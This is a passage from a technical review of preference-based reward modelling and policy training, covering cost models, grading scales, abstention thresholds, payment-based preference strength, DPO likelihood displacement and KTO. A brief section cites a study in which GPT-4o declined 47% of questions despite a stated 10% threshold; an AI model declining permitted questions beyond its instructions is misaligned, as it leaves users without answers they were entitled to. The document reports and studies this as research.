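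Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dropped comparisons and trained the cost model only on safe-or-unsafe labels. They argue that comparisons can outweigh the labels. Even when five answers are all safe, one is the most harmful, and the Bradley–Terry term keeps pushing its cost up. Five answers also form ten pairs but have only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of answers.

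This count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels for every pair. The most harmful of five safe answers appears in four pairs, so four comparisons push its cost up and four copies of its label push it down. When its cost is zero and the others' costs are lower, the labels push harder than the comparisons, so its cost would not settle above zero if the model could set each score freely. A real network shares parameters between answers and can still get their scores wrong, but that would be for a different reason.

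Pandit and colleagues show that the older cost model made strange mistakes. For example, it rated a reply unsafe, with a cost of 0.70, even though the reply called social engineering dangerous and unethical and told the user not to attempt it. They suspect the model reacted to alarming words. In a larger test, the policy from *Safe RLHF* answered 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the answers that each cost model had marked safe.

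| Cost model | Marked safe | Confirmed by experts | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |

The two models were right about equally often when they marked an answer as safe, but the older one did so very rarely and missed at least seven in eight of the safe answers. Zero was the wrong pass mark for these answers, however well the model ranked them. Moving the pass mark might have recovered many of the missed answers, and would be a much smaller change than giving up comparisons.

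The comparison also favoured the new cost model because Pandit and colleagues labelled its training data by their own rule, which counts any information that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. Dai and colleagues' crowd workers had followed a different rule. Part of the disagreement between the two cost models may therefore come from different definitions of "unsafe".

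### Good, normal or bad

Two labels are crude for a quality like helpfulness, but fine scales make it easier for raters to use the numbers differently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses three grades. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every whole number from 1 to 9, and the answer's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Training on comparisons raises the probability that a preferred answer gets a higher number than the rejected one. Even on a scale with fixed ends, these comparisons don't determine whether the scores should be high or low, since scores of 3 and 2 fit a preference as well as 8 and 7.

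Grades show whether an answer is good enough by giving each part of the scale a meaning: 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 6 is normal and 7 to 9 is good. If an annotator grades both painkiller answers as bad but prefers A, the model learns to place both between 1 and 3, with A higher. The two spelling answers go between 7 and 9. When the answers in a pair have different grades, a simple version of the method stops pushing them further apart once each is in its own region. The researchers therefore widen the region that counts as correct, so that training keeps pushing the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. Pairs without grades can still be used as ordinary comparisons, so annotators don't have to grade every pair.

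To test whether the scores reflected absolute quality, experts selected 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly poor ones. A version of the model trained without grades scored most of the good answers above 5 and most of the poor ones below. Training with grades moved the good answers to between 7 and 9 and the poor ones to between 1 and 3. However, clear cases are the easiest to separate, and a pass mark matters most for answers close to it. Training with grades also cut the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%.

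In a test closer to the problem of the least bad answer, the researchers collected 500 role-playing questions, each with five to ten graded answers, and measured how often a reward model's top choice was not a bad answer. The rate was 54.3% for a Bradley–Terry model, 56.1% for the new model without grades, and 59.3% for the new model with grades. Grades helped, but the top choice was still bad on about four questions in ten. For some questions, every answer may have been bad, so no choice could have succeeded and it would have been more useful to score them all low.

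People had graded the role-playing answers by hand, but for general data the researchers used an AI model's grades with simple manual corrections. Accuracy on one set of tasks with checkable answers rose by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy on RewardBench fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points across all four model sizes. The researchers blame these mixed results on errors in the AI-generated grades. A wrong grade can do more damage than a wrong comparison because it moves an answer to another part of the scale and may move similar answers to other prompts with it.

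### Who sets the line

Developers often choose a threshold unintentionally. *TIAR* (2026) examines a common way of training language models to admit that they don't know. A correct answer gets 1 point, declining gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering gets p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is more than the 0 points for declining only if p exceeds 0.5, so the scoring sets the threshold at 50% for every question, whether it is about spelling or drug doses.

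A developer can also work in the other direction, starting from how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses w points, and abstaining scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile only if p, the probability of being correct, is greater than w/(1 + w). If an overdose is 19 times as bad as a correct answer is good, p must be above 95%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970.

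In Rho and Lee's model, an answer that scores zero also has a 50% chance of being accepted when it is the only one offered. A developer who wants 95% of annotators to accept an answer would need a pass mark of ln(19), or about 2.9. Even that pass mark measures acceptance rather than correctness, since annotators who don't know the safe dose may accept an answer that recommends four times as much.

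Telling a language model what threshold to use does not ensure that the model will follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a study in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. It also cites work in which adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models decline more often. Annotators may react similarly to a reject button. If a more prominent button leads to more rejections, it will lower every score in Rho and Lee's model, even though the answers are the same.

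The threshold for a good enough answer also moves when nobody redesigns anything. Chen and colleagues identified 14 pairs of unchanged models that Chatbot Arena users had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all 14 pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average, over a typical gap of about five months. New users contributed to the rise. On their first recorded vote, users were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair for each month later they arrived. Seeing a strong model in the previous round didn't make users harsher, which suggests that their standards shifted slowly.

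Under Rho and Lee's formula, a rise in rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% would lower a reward model's scores for both answers by about 0.5, if ties count as acceptances. An answer that scored 0.3 in the first period would score −0.2 in the second, changing from acceptable to unacceptable even though its text stayed the same. A developer who pools rejections from both periods would train on a mixture of the two standards. Comparisons, which stayed stable on the Arena in 2024, would be affected much less.

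Chen and colleagues advise developers to record when people made each absolute judgment. Their correction with unchanged models still lets the prompts vary, so for a stricter correction they suggest having people judge a fixed set of prompts and answers again with each new batch. If annotators used to reject 15% of the fixed set and now reject 23%, the developer can estimate the shift and subtract it. They also recommend asking, for every pair, both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, so that a change in one kind of judgment isn't confused with a change in the other.

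Subtracting the shift isn't always right, because users' needs may have grown. The old standard may also have been wrong, as when annotators learn to check doses against a child's weight and start rejecting answers they used to accept. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest reporting acceptance by both the fixed standard and the current one.

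## How to measure how much better one answer is

Developers often have to choose between two improvements when training a model, because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, and a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" don't help with this choice. Whitfill and Slocum proved in 2025 that comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't contain enough information for any algorithm to make these choices correctly.

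### The same comparisons with different best models

The theorem is about preferences between whole models, such as a developer preferring to release one model over another. Suppose two developers have to choose between models A and B from the earlier example, where A avoids a critical medical error and B is slightly better on two other prompts. One developer runs a health service, and the other runs a proofreading tool that rarely gets medical questions.

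| | Gain from A on prompt 1 | Gain from B on prompt 2 | Gain from B on prompt 3 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A, by 100 to 0.4 |
| Proofreading tool | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | B, by 0.4 to 0.1 |

Both developers prefer A's answer on the first prompt and B's answers on the other two, so if each labels the comparisons, the two datasets will be identical. An algorithm given only these datasets has to pick the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them. The published proof uses the same argument with two prompts. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers can agree on the better answer to every prompt and still weigh the prompts differently.

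The theorem rules out an algorithm that is right for every possible preference and every set of available models. It doesn't show that comparisons usually lead to the wrong model. If one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it.

To see whether training involves trade-offs between prompts, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss, which means training had moved the policy towards the worse answer on those examples. Some of this may be a failure to generalise to new prompts rather than a trade-off.

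In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) asked how large the loss can be. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, and further training as learning when to use each one. Because the model can't tell all prompts apart, it has to use the same strategy for many of them. The table gives an example based on theirs, with three prompts the model can't distinguish.

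| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Points from rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in prompts 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All-rounder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Specialist in prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column gives the answers to each prompt 2, 1 or 0 points by rank, as in a forced-choice block. According to earlier work that Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite, standard training on comparisons is equivalent to this count. The first strategy scores highest, even though the all-rounder has the highest total value. The all-rounder never gives the best answer, and the rankings don't record how narrowly it loses.

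For any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is provably some objective on which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of strategies. This worst-case result holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. A modest number of numerical judgments, proportional to the square of log m, is enough to keep the factor below a fixed limit.

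"Relative and Absolute Judgments in Aligning AI with Human Evaluations" suggests that careful reasoning may often be the all-rounder. In its test, Gemini 2.0 Pro chose between two correct answers to each of 50 maths and reasoning questions. One answer in each pair went back over its earlier steps, and Gemini usually preferred the more direct one. Going back over the steps is useful when there is a mistake to catch, but only adds length when both answers are already correct.

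A similar loss can occur when developers pool comparisons from many users. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far the resulting model can fall short of the best average utility when the comparisons don't record how much each user cares. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't depend on disagreement between users, because each developer in the example has the problem even when considered individually.

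### Why frequency is a poor substitute

Real annotators are inconsistent, and the Bradley–Terry model uses this inconsistency to estimate how much better one answer is than another. This can work in principle. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while comparisons with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula also reveal the sizes of the differences. But the result requires many judgments of every pair and depends heavily on the errors having exactly this form.

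Zhao, Dai and Awasthi consider a different rule, in which the probability of choosing an answer is its value divided by the sum of the two values. An answer worth 0.9 is then chosen over one worth 0.3 with probability 75%, the same as for answers worth 0.009 and 0.003, although the first difference is a hundred times as large. They prove that the worst-case loss under this rule is at least proportional to m. A developer who sees only the choices has no independent way to check which rule the annotators follow.

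Even the Bradley–Terry formula can give the same score difference to corrections that differ in importance. If correcting a spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice each win 99 comparisons out of 100, the formula gives both a difference of about 4.6. The medical correction is more important, but it can't win 500 times as often because the spelling correction already wins 99% of the time.

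The opposite error is possible too, because an important difference may be hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over another as

η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would find after careful thought, β is how much of it they notice, and η is a tendency to choose one answer for other reasons, such as its position or format. If η is zero, a spelling fix with Δ = 1 and β = 4 wins 98% of the time, while the correction of a subtle overdose, with Δ = 10 and β = 0.05, wins only 62%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these win rates gives differences of 4 and 0.5, so the spelling fix appears eight times as important as the overdose correction when it is really a tenth as important.

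Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the three quantities, no matter how many a developer collects. Uneven attention can reverse the ranking of answers to a single prompt. In one example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but C's faults are much easier to see beside B than beside A. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Most people pick the better answer in each pair, but the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score because B beats C by so much.

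Votes on Chatbot Arena also contain cyclic patterns too large to be sampling noise, which no single set of scores can reproduce. Xing's model predicts such patterns, but they could also arise because voters value different things. They are therefore better evidence against the Bradley–Terry model than for Xing's model.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators directly. The annotator puts the better answer on top and enters the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and take the worse answer. If w is this amount for a move from answer y to answer y′, the reward model minimises

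(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

averaged over the dataset. With payments covering every prompt and pair of answers, and provided that the amounts are accurate, they prove that maximising this reward always selects the model the developer prefers.

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments on answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The annotators reported that adding an amount made each judgment take about 6% to 10% longer. One of the highest amounts, 6.34, was for a proper answer to a question about data structures when the alternative was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". One of the lowest, 0.13, was for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

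The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum used each annotator's judgments on the three prompts to set the weights in a mixture of the two models, and counted the result as correct if the model the annotator preferred overall got more weight. Over 401 cases, training on payments was correct 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons.

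The methods chose different models in only 48 cases. Payments were right in 91.7% of these and comparisons in 33.3%. The percentages total more than 100% because both methods count as right when the annotator likes the two models equally, which seems to have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, payments were right 32 times and comparisons 4 times.

This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about what annotators want overall. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the measured advantage may be somewhat inflated. Comparisons alone also did fairly well, because the model that wins on most of three prompts usually has the larger total gain.

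In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the labels. A policy trained on the exact differences between the reward model's scores achieved a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on which answer scored higher. This shows how useful it would be to measure perfectly how much better one answer is, but human payments are a much noisier measure.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the human judgments. The table shows how often each policy favoured the answer annotators preferred on pairs kept out of training, and how often it beat GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

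| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| All pairs, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and sorted the pairs into substance and style. The policy loses accuracy on style and gains some on differences that matter more, which is the pattern payments should produce. A developer whose users care mostly about polish might prefer the other policy.

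But the evidence is weak. Both policies were close to chance over all pairs, and the results depended strongly on how tightly training kept the policy to its starting point. With a looser setting, the payment-trained policy favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, and with a tighter one both policies did so only 34% of the time. The style figures match six and five correct answers out of nine, so there may have been very few such pairs. The Arena-Hard result is a relative gain of 55%, but it has no significance test, and both policies lost to GPT-4 more than nine times in ten.

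Whitfill and Slocum also report that a policy trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. They take this as evidence that the amounts are not just noise. But the test favours the policy trained on payments, because training to minimise squared error teaches it to make cautious predictions, which would reduce the error even if the amounts were mostly noise.

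### What a stated payment measures

The annotators' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared hypothetical and real payments across 28 studies. The median hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the real one, though some ratios were far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 87 studies, reports that hypothetical payments overstate real ones by a factor of two.

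Overstating every difference by the same factor wouldn't change which model has the larger total. But *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found that people overstate more for expensive products. Suppose they double the value of large improvements and add only 20% to small ones. Three small improvements worth $4 each are worth more in total than one large improvement worth $10, but people would state $14.40 for the three small ones and $20 for the large one. These studies are about consumer goods and similar purchases, so the size of the distortion for language models' answers is unknown.

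A dollar also has to represent the same strength of preference for every annotator. A wealthy annotator may offer $20 for an improvement that another values just as much but would pay only $2 for. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This rescaling is harmless for one person's preferences, for the same reason that a constant overstatement is, but it can cause errors when the developer pools several people's judgments.

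Suppose one annotator receives mostly medical prompts and gives amounts with a standard deviation of $20, while another receives mostly spelling prompts and gives amounts with a standard deviation of 50 cents. After rescaling, a $20 medical correction and a 50-cent spelling fix both count as 1, which removes the difference that the payments were meant to record. Assigning prompts at random would mostly prevent this. Only one annotator judged each pair in the training data, so nobody can use it to check the annotators' scales against each other. Several people judged a small separate set, and they agreed about 67% of the time.

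Payments don't solve the problem of hidden differences either. An annotator who doesn't notice that an answer recommends an overdose won't offer anything to correct it, and may pay for that answer because it is easier to read. The amounts measure how important a difference seems to the annotator, which is useful only if the annotator understands its consequences.

### Relative judgments that reveal size

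The theorem applies to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Other relative judgments can show how much better one answer is without asking anyone for a number. For example, evaluators could choose between the medical correction and both of the other improvements together. Those judging for the health service would choose differently from those judging for the proofreading tool.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) draws on a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, who showed that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking differences from smallest to largest is enough to determine their relative sizes. If someone considers the step from answer C to answer B as large as the step from B to A, then the step from C to A is twice as large as either. With enough judgments of this kind, only the scale's zero and unit are left to choose.

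Comparing the answers themselves across prompts is a different task. Someone who says that a good spelling answer is better than a dangerous medical one has ranked them, but hasn't said how much an improvement would help either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), an earlier version of Sun and colleagues' paper, argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers to pick the best of several samples. That is right, but picking the best answer to one prompt involves no trade-off with another prompt. The paper argues for cross-prompt comparisons on the grounds that annotators should make fewer mistakes on them, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

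Choices between gambles can also show how much better one answer is. A developer could ask an annotator to choose between a guaranteed spelling fix and a small chance of correcting the medical error, then vary the chance until the annotator has no preference. If the spelling fix is worth 0.2 and the medical correction 100, this happens at a probability of 0.2%, because 0.002 × 100 = 0.2. Shuford and colleagues used the same principle to value birthday gifts.

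*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows why ranking outcomes isn't always enough when actions have uncertain results. Two reward functions can rank every outcome the same way and still lead to different actions, because one makes a small chance of the best outcome worth the risk and the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between gambles determine a reward function except for its unit and some changes that don't affect those preferences.

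Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying gambles in future work. Gambles avoid the problem that a dollar is worth more to some people than to others, but they require annotators to think clearly about probabilities. For differences this large, the whole measurement depends on whether an annotator would accept a 0.2% chance but reject a 0.1% chance, and few people could say.

Payments and gambles of this kind measure only how much better one answer is than another, so they leave each prompt's offset unknown. This doesn't affect the choice between models that answer the same prompts, because the offsets are the same for every model. But a developer who wants to withhold both painkiller answers still needs an absolute judgment.

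### Slightly better and much better

Developers more often ask annotators to grade their preferences in words, such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A common way to use these grades is to give each one a margin m and change the Bradley–Terry loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d to

−log σ(r_c − r_d − m)

If "much better" has a margin of 3, the reward model has to score the better answer 3 points above the other before this loss is as low as the ordinary loss would be for equal scores. The developer chooses the margins. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) by default gives the grades equally spaced margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Margins of 1, 2 and 50 would preserve the annotators' order just as well but make strong preferences count for far more.

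The evidence for margins is mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated the strength of each preference and found that margins improved reward models. It also cites earlier work in which margins helped most when the two answers were easy to tell apart. According to Lambert, Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

Wang and colleagues tested the margin loss on the graded preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. Its overall score on RewardBench was the same as with the ordinary loss. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.6 on safety but fell from 97.9 to 94.8 on reasoning. The weighted version did better in their tests. It multiplies the ordinary loss by the margin, so a "much better" pair counts three times, but it doesn't require any particular gap between the scores.

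Kaufmann and colleagues avoid choosing margins altogether. Their method ranks whole comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger differences in score. It can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, so one person's "clear" preference never has to match another's. They tested three signs of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair:

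- Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model, which was not statistically significant.
- Agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.
- Response time, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is strong, performed poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to explain their choices.

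The success of agreement doesn't necessarily support using frequency to measure how much better one answer is, because agreement also identifies labels that are likely to be correct. A reward model that relies more on those labels will pick the better answer more often, even if it learns nothing about importance. RewardBench 2 can't distinguish this effect from learning importance, because it tests whether a reward model prefers the right answer and doesn't penalise a missed overdose more than a missed spelling mistake.

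## What policy training does with relative and absolute signals

An unknown prompt offset can change the result when a developer filters data or applies a pass mark. Policy training is less sensitive to offsets because a policy only divides its probability among the possible answers to each prompt. In theory the offset makes no difference, but practical training methods only approximate the theory.

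### When the level makes no difference

Developers usually train a policy to earn a high average reward while staying close to a reference model, which is normally the model they started from. From the reward they subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes its own answers than the reference model did. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

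π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for answer y. Z(x) is the sum of the numerators for all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset c(x) multiplies both the numerators and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that rewards that differ only by a prompt offset have the same ideal policy.

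The table applies the formula to the earlier painkiller scores, with β = 1 and only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference model | Original score | Score with offset | Ideal policy for either score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −8 | 8 | 81% |
| B | 30% | −9 | 7 | 18% |
| C | 20% | −12 | 4 | 1% |

All three answers recommend an overdose, so this policy always recommends one. Knowing the true level of the scores wouldn't help, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 however bad the answers are, just as the points in a forced-choice block have a fixed total.

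### When it matters during training

A real policy approaches this ideal through many small updates, each based on a few sampled answers. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this step, a second network predicts the average reward for each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this prediction. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

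Suppose the second network starts by predicting 0 for every prompt. If the policy samples answer A and its score is −8, the first update makes A less probable, even though A is the best of the three. With the offset, A scores 8 and the update makes it more probable. In a simple update, the offset cancels when averaged over everything the policy might sample, but a few samples can be far from the average. The cancellation isn't exact in PPO, because PPO limits how far one update can move a probability, and the limit depends on the sign of the advantage. The problem fades as the second network learns to predict the offset. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that PPO can make different updates for two reward models that contain the same preference information.

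Offsets can also interfere with training when different prompts push the same parameters in different directions. Suppose a developer subtracts one average from all the scores in a batch containing two spelling answers (6 and 5) and two painkiller answers (−8 and −9). The average is −1.5, so the update favours both spelling answers and disfavours both painkiller answers. Adding the offset of 16 to the painkiller scores raises the average to 6.5, so the update does the opposite. The offset changes the path of training but not which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every policy's average reward.

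The missing level has a more lasting effect on whether the policy answers at all. Suppose a response that declines to give a dose and sends the parent to a pharmacist always scores 0. The reference model gives this response 10% of the time and answer A, which recommends an overdose, 90% of the time. If A scores −8, the ideal policy recommends the overdose in only 0.3% of its responses. If A scores 8, the ideal policy recommends it more than 99.9% of the time. Both scores fit the annotators' choices equally well if they have compared A only with other overdoses. A comparison with a declining response would have supplied the missing level, which here is the difference between A's score and the score for declining.

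### Why both probabilities can fall

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, by rearranging the formula for the ideal policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Let p_c and p_d be the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, and q_c and q_d the reference model's. The loss for the pair is

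−log σ(β log(p_c/q_c) − β log(p_d/q_d))

Dividing both p_c and p_d by ten leaves this loss unchanged. The table shows two possible results of training on one pair, with β = 1.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.69 |
| First result | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Second result | 4% | 1% | 95% | 0.22 |

The second result would be impossible if the dataset compared every possible answer, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But a typical dataset has two answers per prompt, and the loss doesn't directly control the probabilities of the others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper, points out that DPO gets no preference signal about an answer that never appears in the data. Such an answer can still become more probable as a side effect of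 training.

A fall in both probabilities can be harmless or even desirable. Both should fall for the two answers that recommend a painkiller overdose, provided that the lost probability moves to a safe answer, but neither needs to fall for the two correct spelling answers. DPO treats the two pairs the same way, and where the lost probability goes depends on the network.

### Where the probability goes

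Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", using a single prompt in each run. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. In other runs, the probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space before it.

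Displacement can make safety training counterproductive. When Razin and colleagues used comparisons to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute displacement to pairs whose answers have similar representations inside the network, because an update that makes the rejected answer less probable then also makes the chosen one less probable. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.

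*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen answers become less probable on test data as well as on the training pairs. This displacement can get worse as training continues. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries. Of the chosen summaries that became less probable in the first pass through the data, 99.6% became even less probable in each of the next three. The trained model's win rate against the original model, with GPT-4 comparing their summaries, also fell.

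| Passes through the data | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO as an alternative to DPO. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies only to answers in the dataset. In the best solution to that problem, every such answer has at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This happens because each answer in the dataset contributes a penalty proportional to t log t, where t is its new probability divided by its old one, and this function is lowest at t = 1/e. SquaredPO replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. With SquaredPO, the chosen summaries still became less probable, but by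 much less than with DPO. SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but, with a win rate of 51%, barely improved on the original model.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme cases in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to each of several thousand driving situations, using a loss based on the average log-probability per token. On situations kept out of training, the model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. When it wrote its own responses, 96% degenerated, nearly all into repetitions of one meaningless token. The same loss caused a collapse in 14 of 17 base models.

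The researchers traced the failure to a shift in the network's final internal state that was nearly identical for chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsed models, the shift lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. Such a shift barely changes a loss that depends only on the gap. Two experiments gave unusually direct evidence that the shift caused the collapse. Adding the learned shift to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed Llama-2 model's output scores cut the share of degenerate responses on 60 prompts from 100% to zero.

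Ordinary DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues explain this by the size the gap between answers must reach before each loss stops widening it, which is about 42 per token for their ranking loss and 0.3 for DPO. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss didn't help. Across 17 runs on a general dataset, those that ranked unseen answers more accurately tended to produce worse text according to two independent reward models, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. The runs used losses of very different strengths, so accurate ranking need not be harmful in itself. But a developer who monitors only ranking accuracy could miss a decline in text quality.

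### Repairs that set a level

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, look for the cause in the loss itself. They split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. The penalty needs no labels, so it could cover every possible answer, but standard DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs. Their method restores the rest of the penalty by treating all the unlabelled answers as one extra answer, which gets the probability left over from the labelled ones. In the second training result in the table, the extra answer's probability rises from 60% to 95%, and the restored penalty would discourage that increase.

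Other repairs add a term that keeps each answer's probability near its original value. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such a term keeps the chosen answers about as probable as before under DPO. In Li, Javanmardi and colleagues' harsher setting, the same method still left 78% of the displaced probability on a single token. Their own method excludes the shared shift from the ranking loss and penalises the shift directly. It prevented collapse in all four base models they tested, even when three of them received up to three times the usual amount of training, and ranking accuracy fell only a little.

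A developer should be careful about always keeping the chosen answer probable. This is sensible when the answer is correct, but in the painkiller pair the chosen answer gives a dangerous dose. The developer can tell the two cases apart only by judging the answer itself.

### Training on labels for single answers

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses such judgments. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each answer desirable or undesirable, with no need for a second answer to the same prompt. The method takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If s is the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, and z is the reference point, the losses are

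for a desirable answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(s − z)))

for an undesirable answer: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z − s)))

The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer give one kind of label more influence. KTO sets z to the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of s over the policy's own answers. A desirable answer therefore has to gain more probability than the policy's typical answer. Training lowers the probability of both painkiller answers if both are labeled undesirable, and raises the probability of both spelling answers if both are labeled desirable. The labels are absolute, but z changes with the policy and is not a standard of quality.

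KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. But for the main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues converted each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer. This treats "better" as "good", so it would label the smaller overdose desirable. The result shows that training can work without keeping answers in pairs, but the comparison doesn't measure what real judgments of acceptability would add. Such judgments are often unbalanced, but KTO still matched DPO after the researchers removed up to 90% of the desirable examples. Guo and colleagues' method also accepts labels on single answers, and it performed about as well with 100 undesirable answers for every desirable one as with equal numbers.

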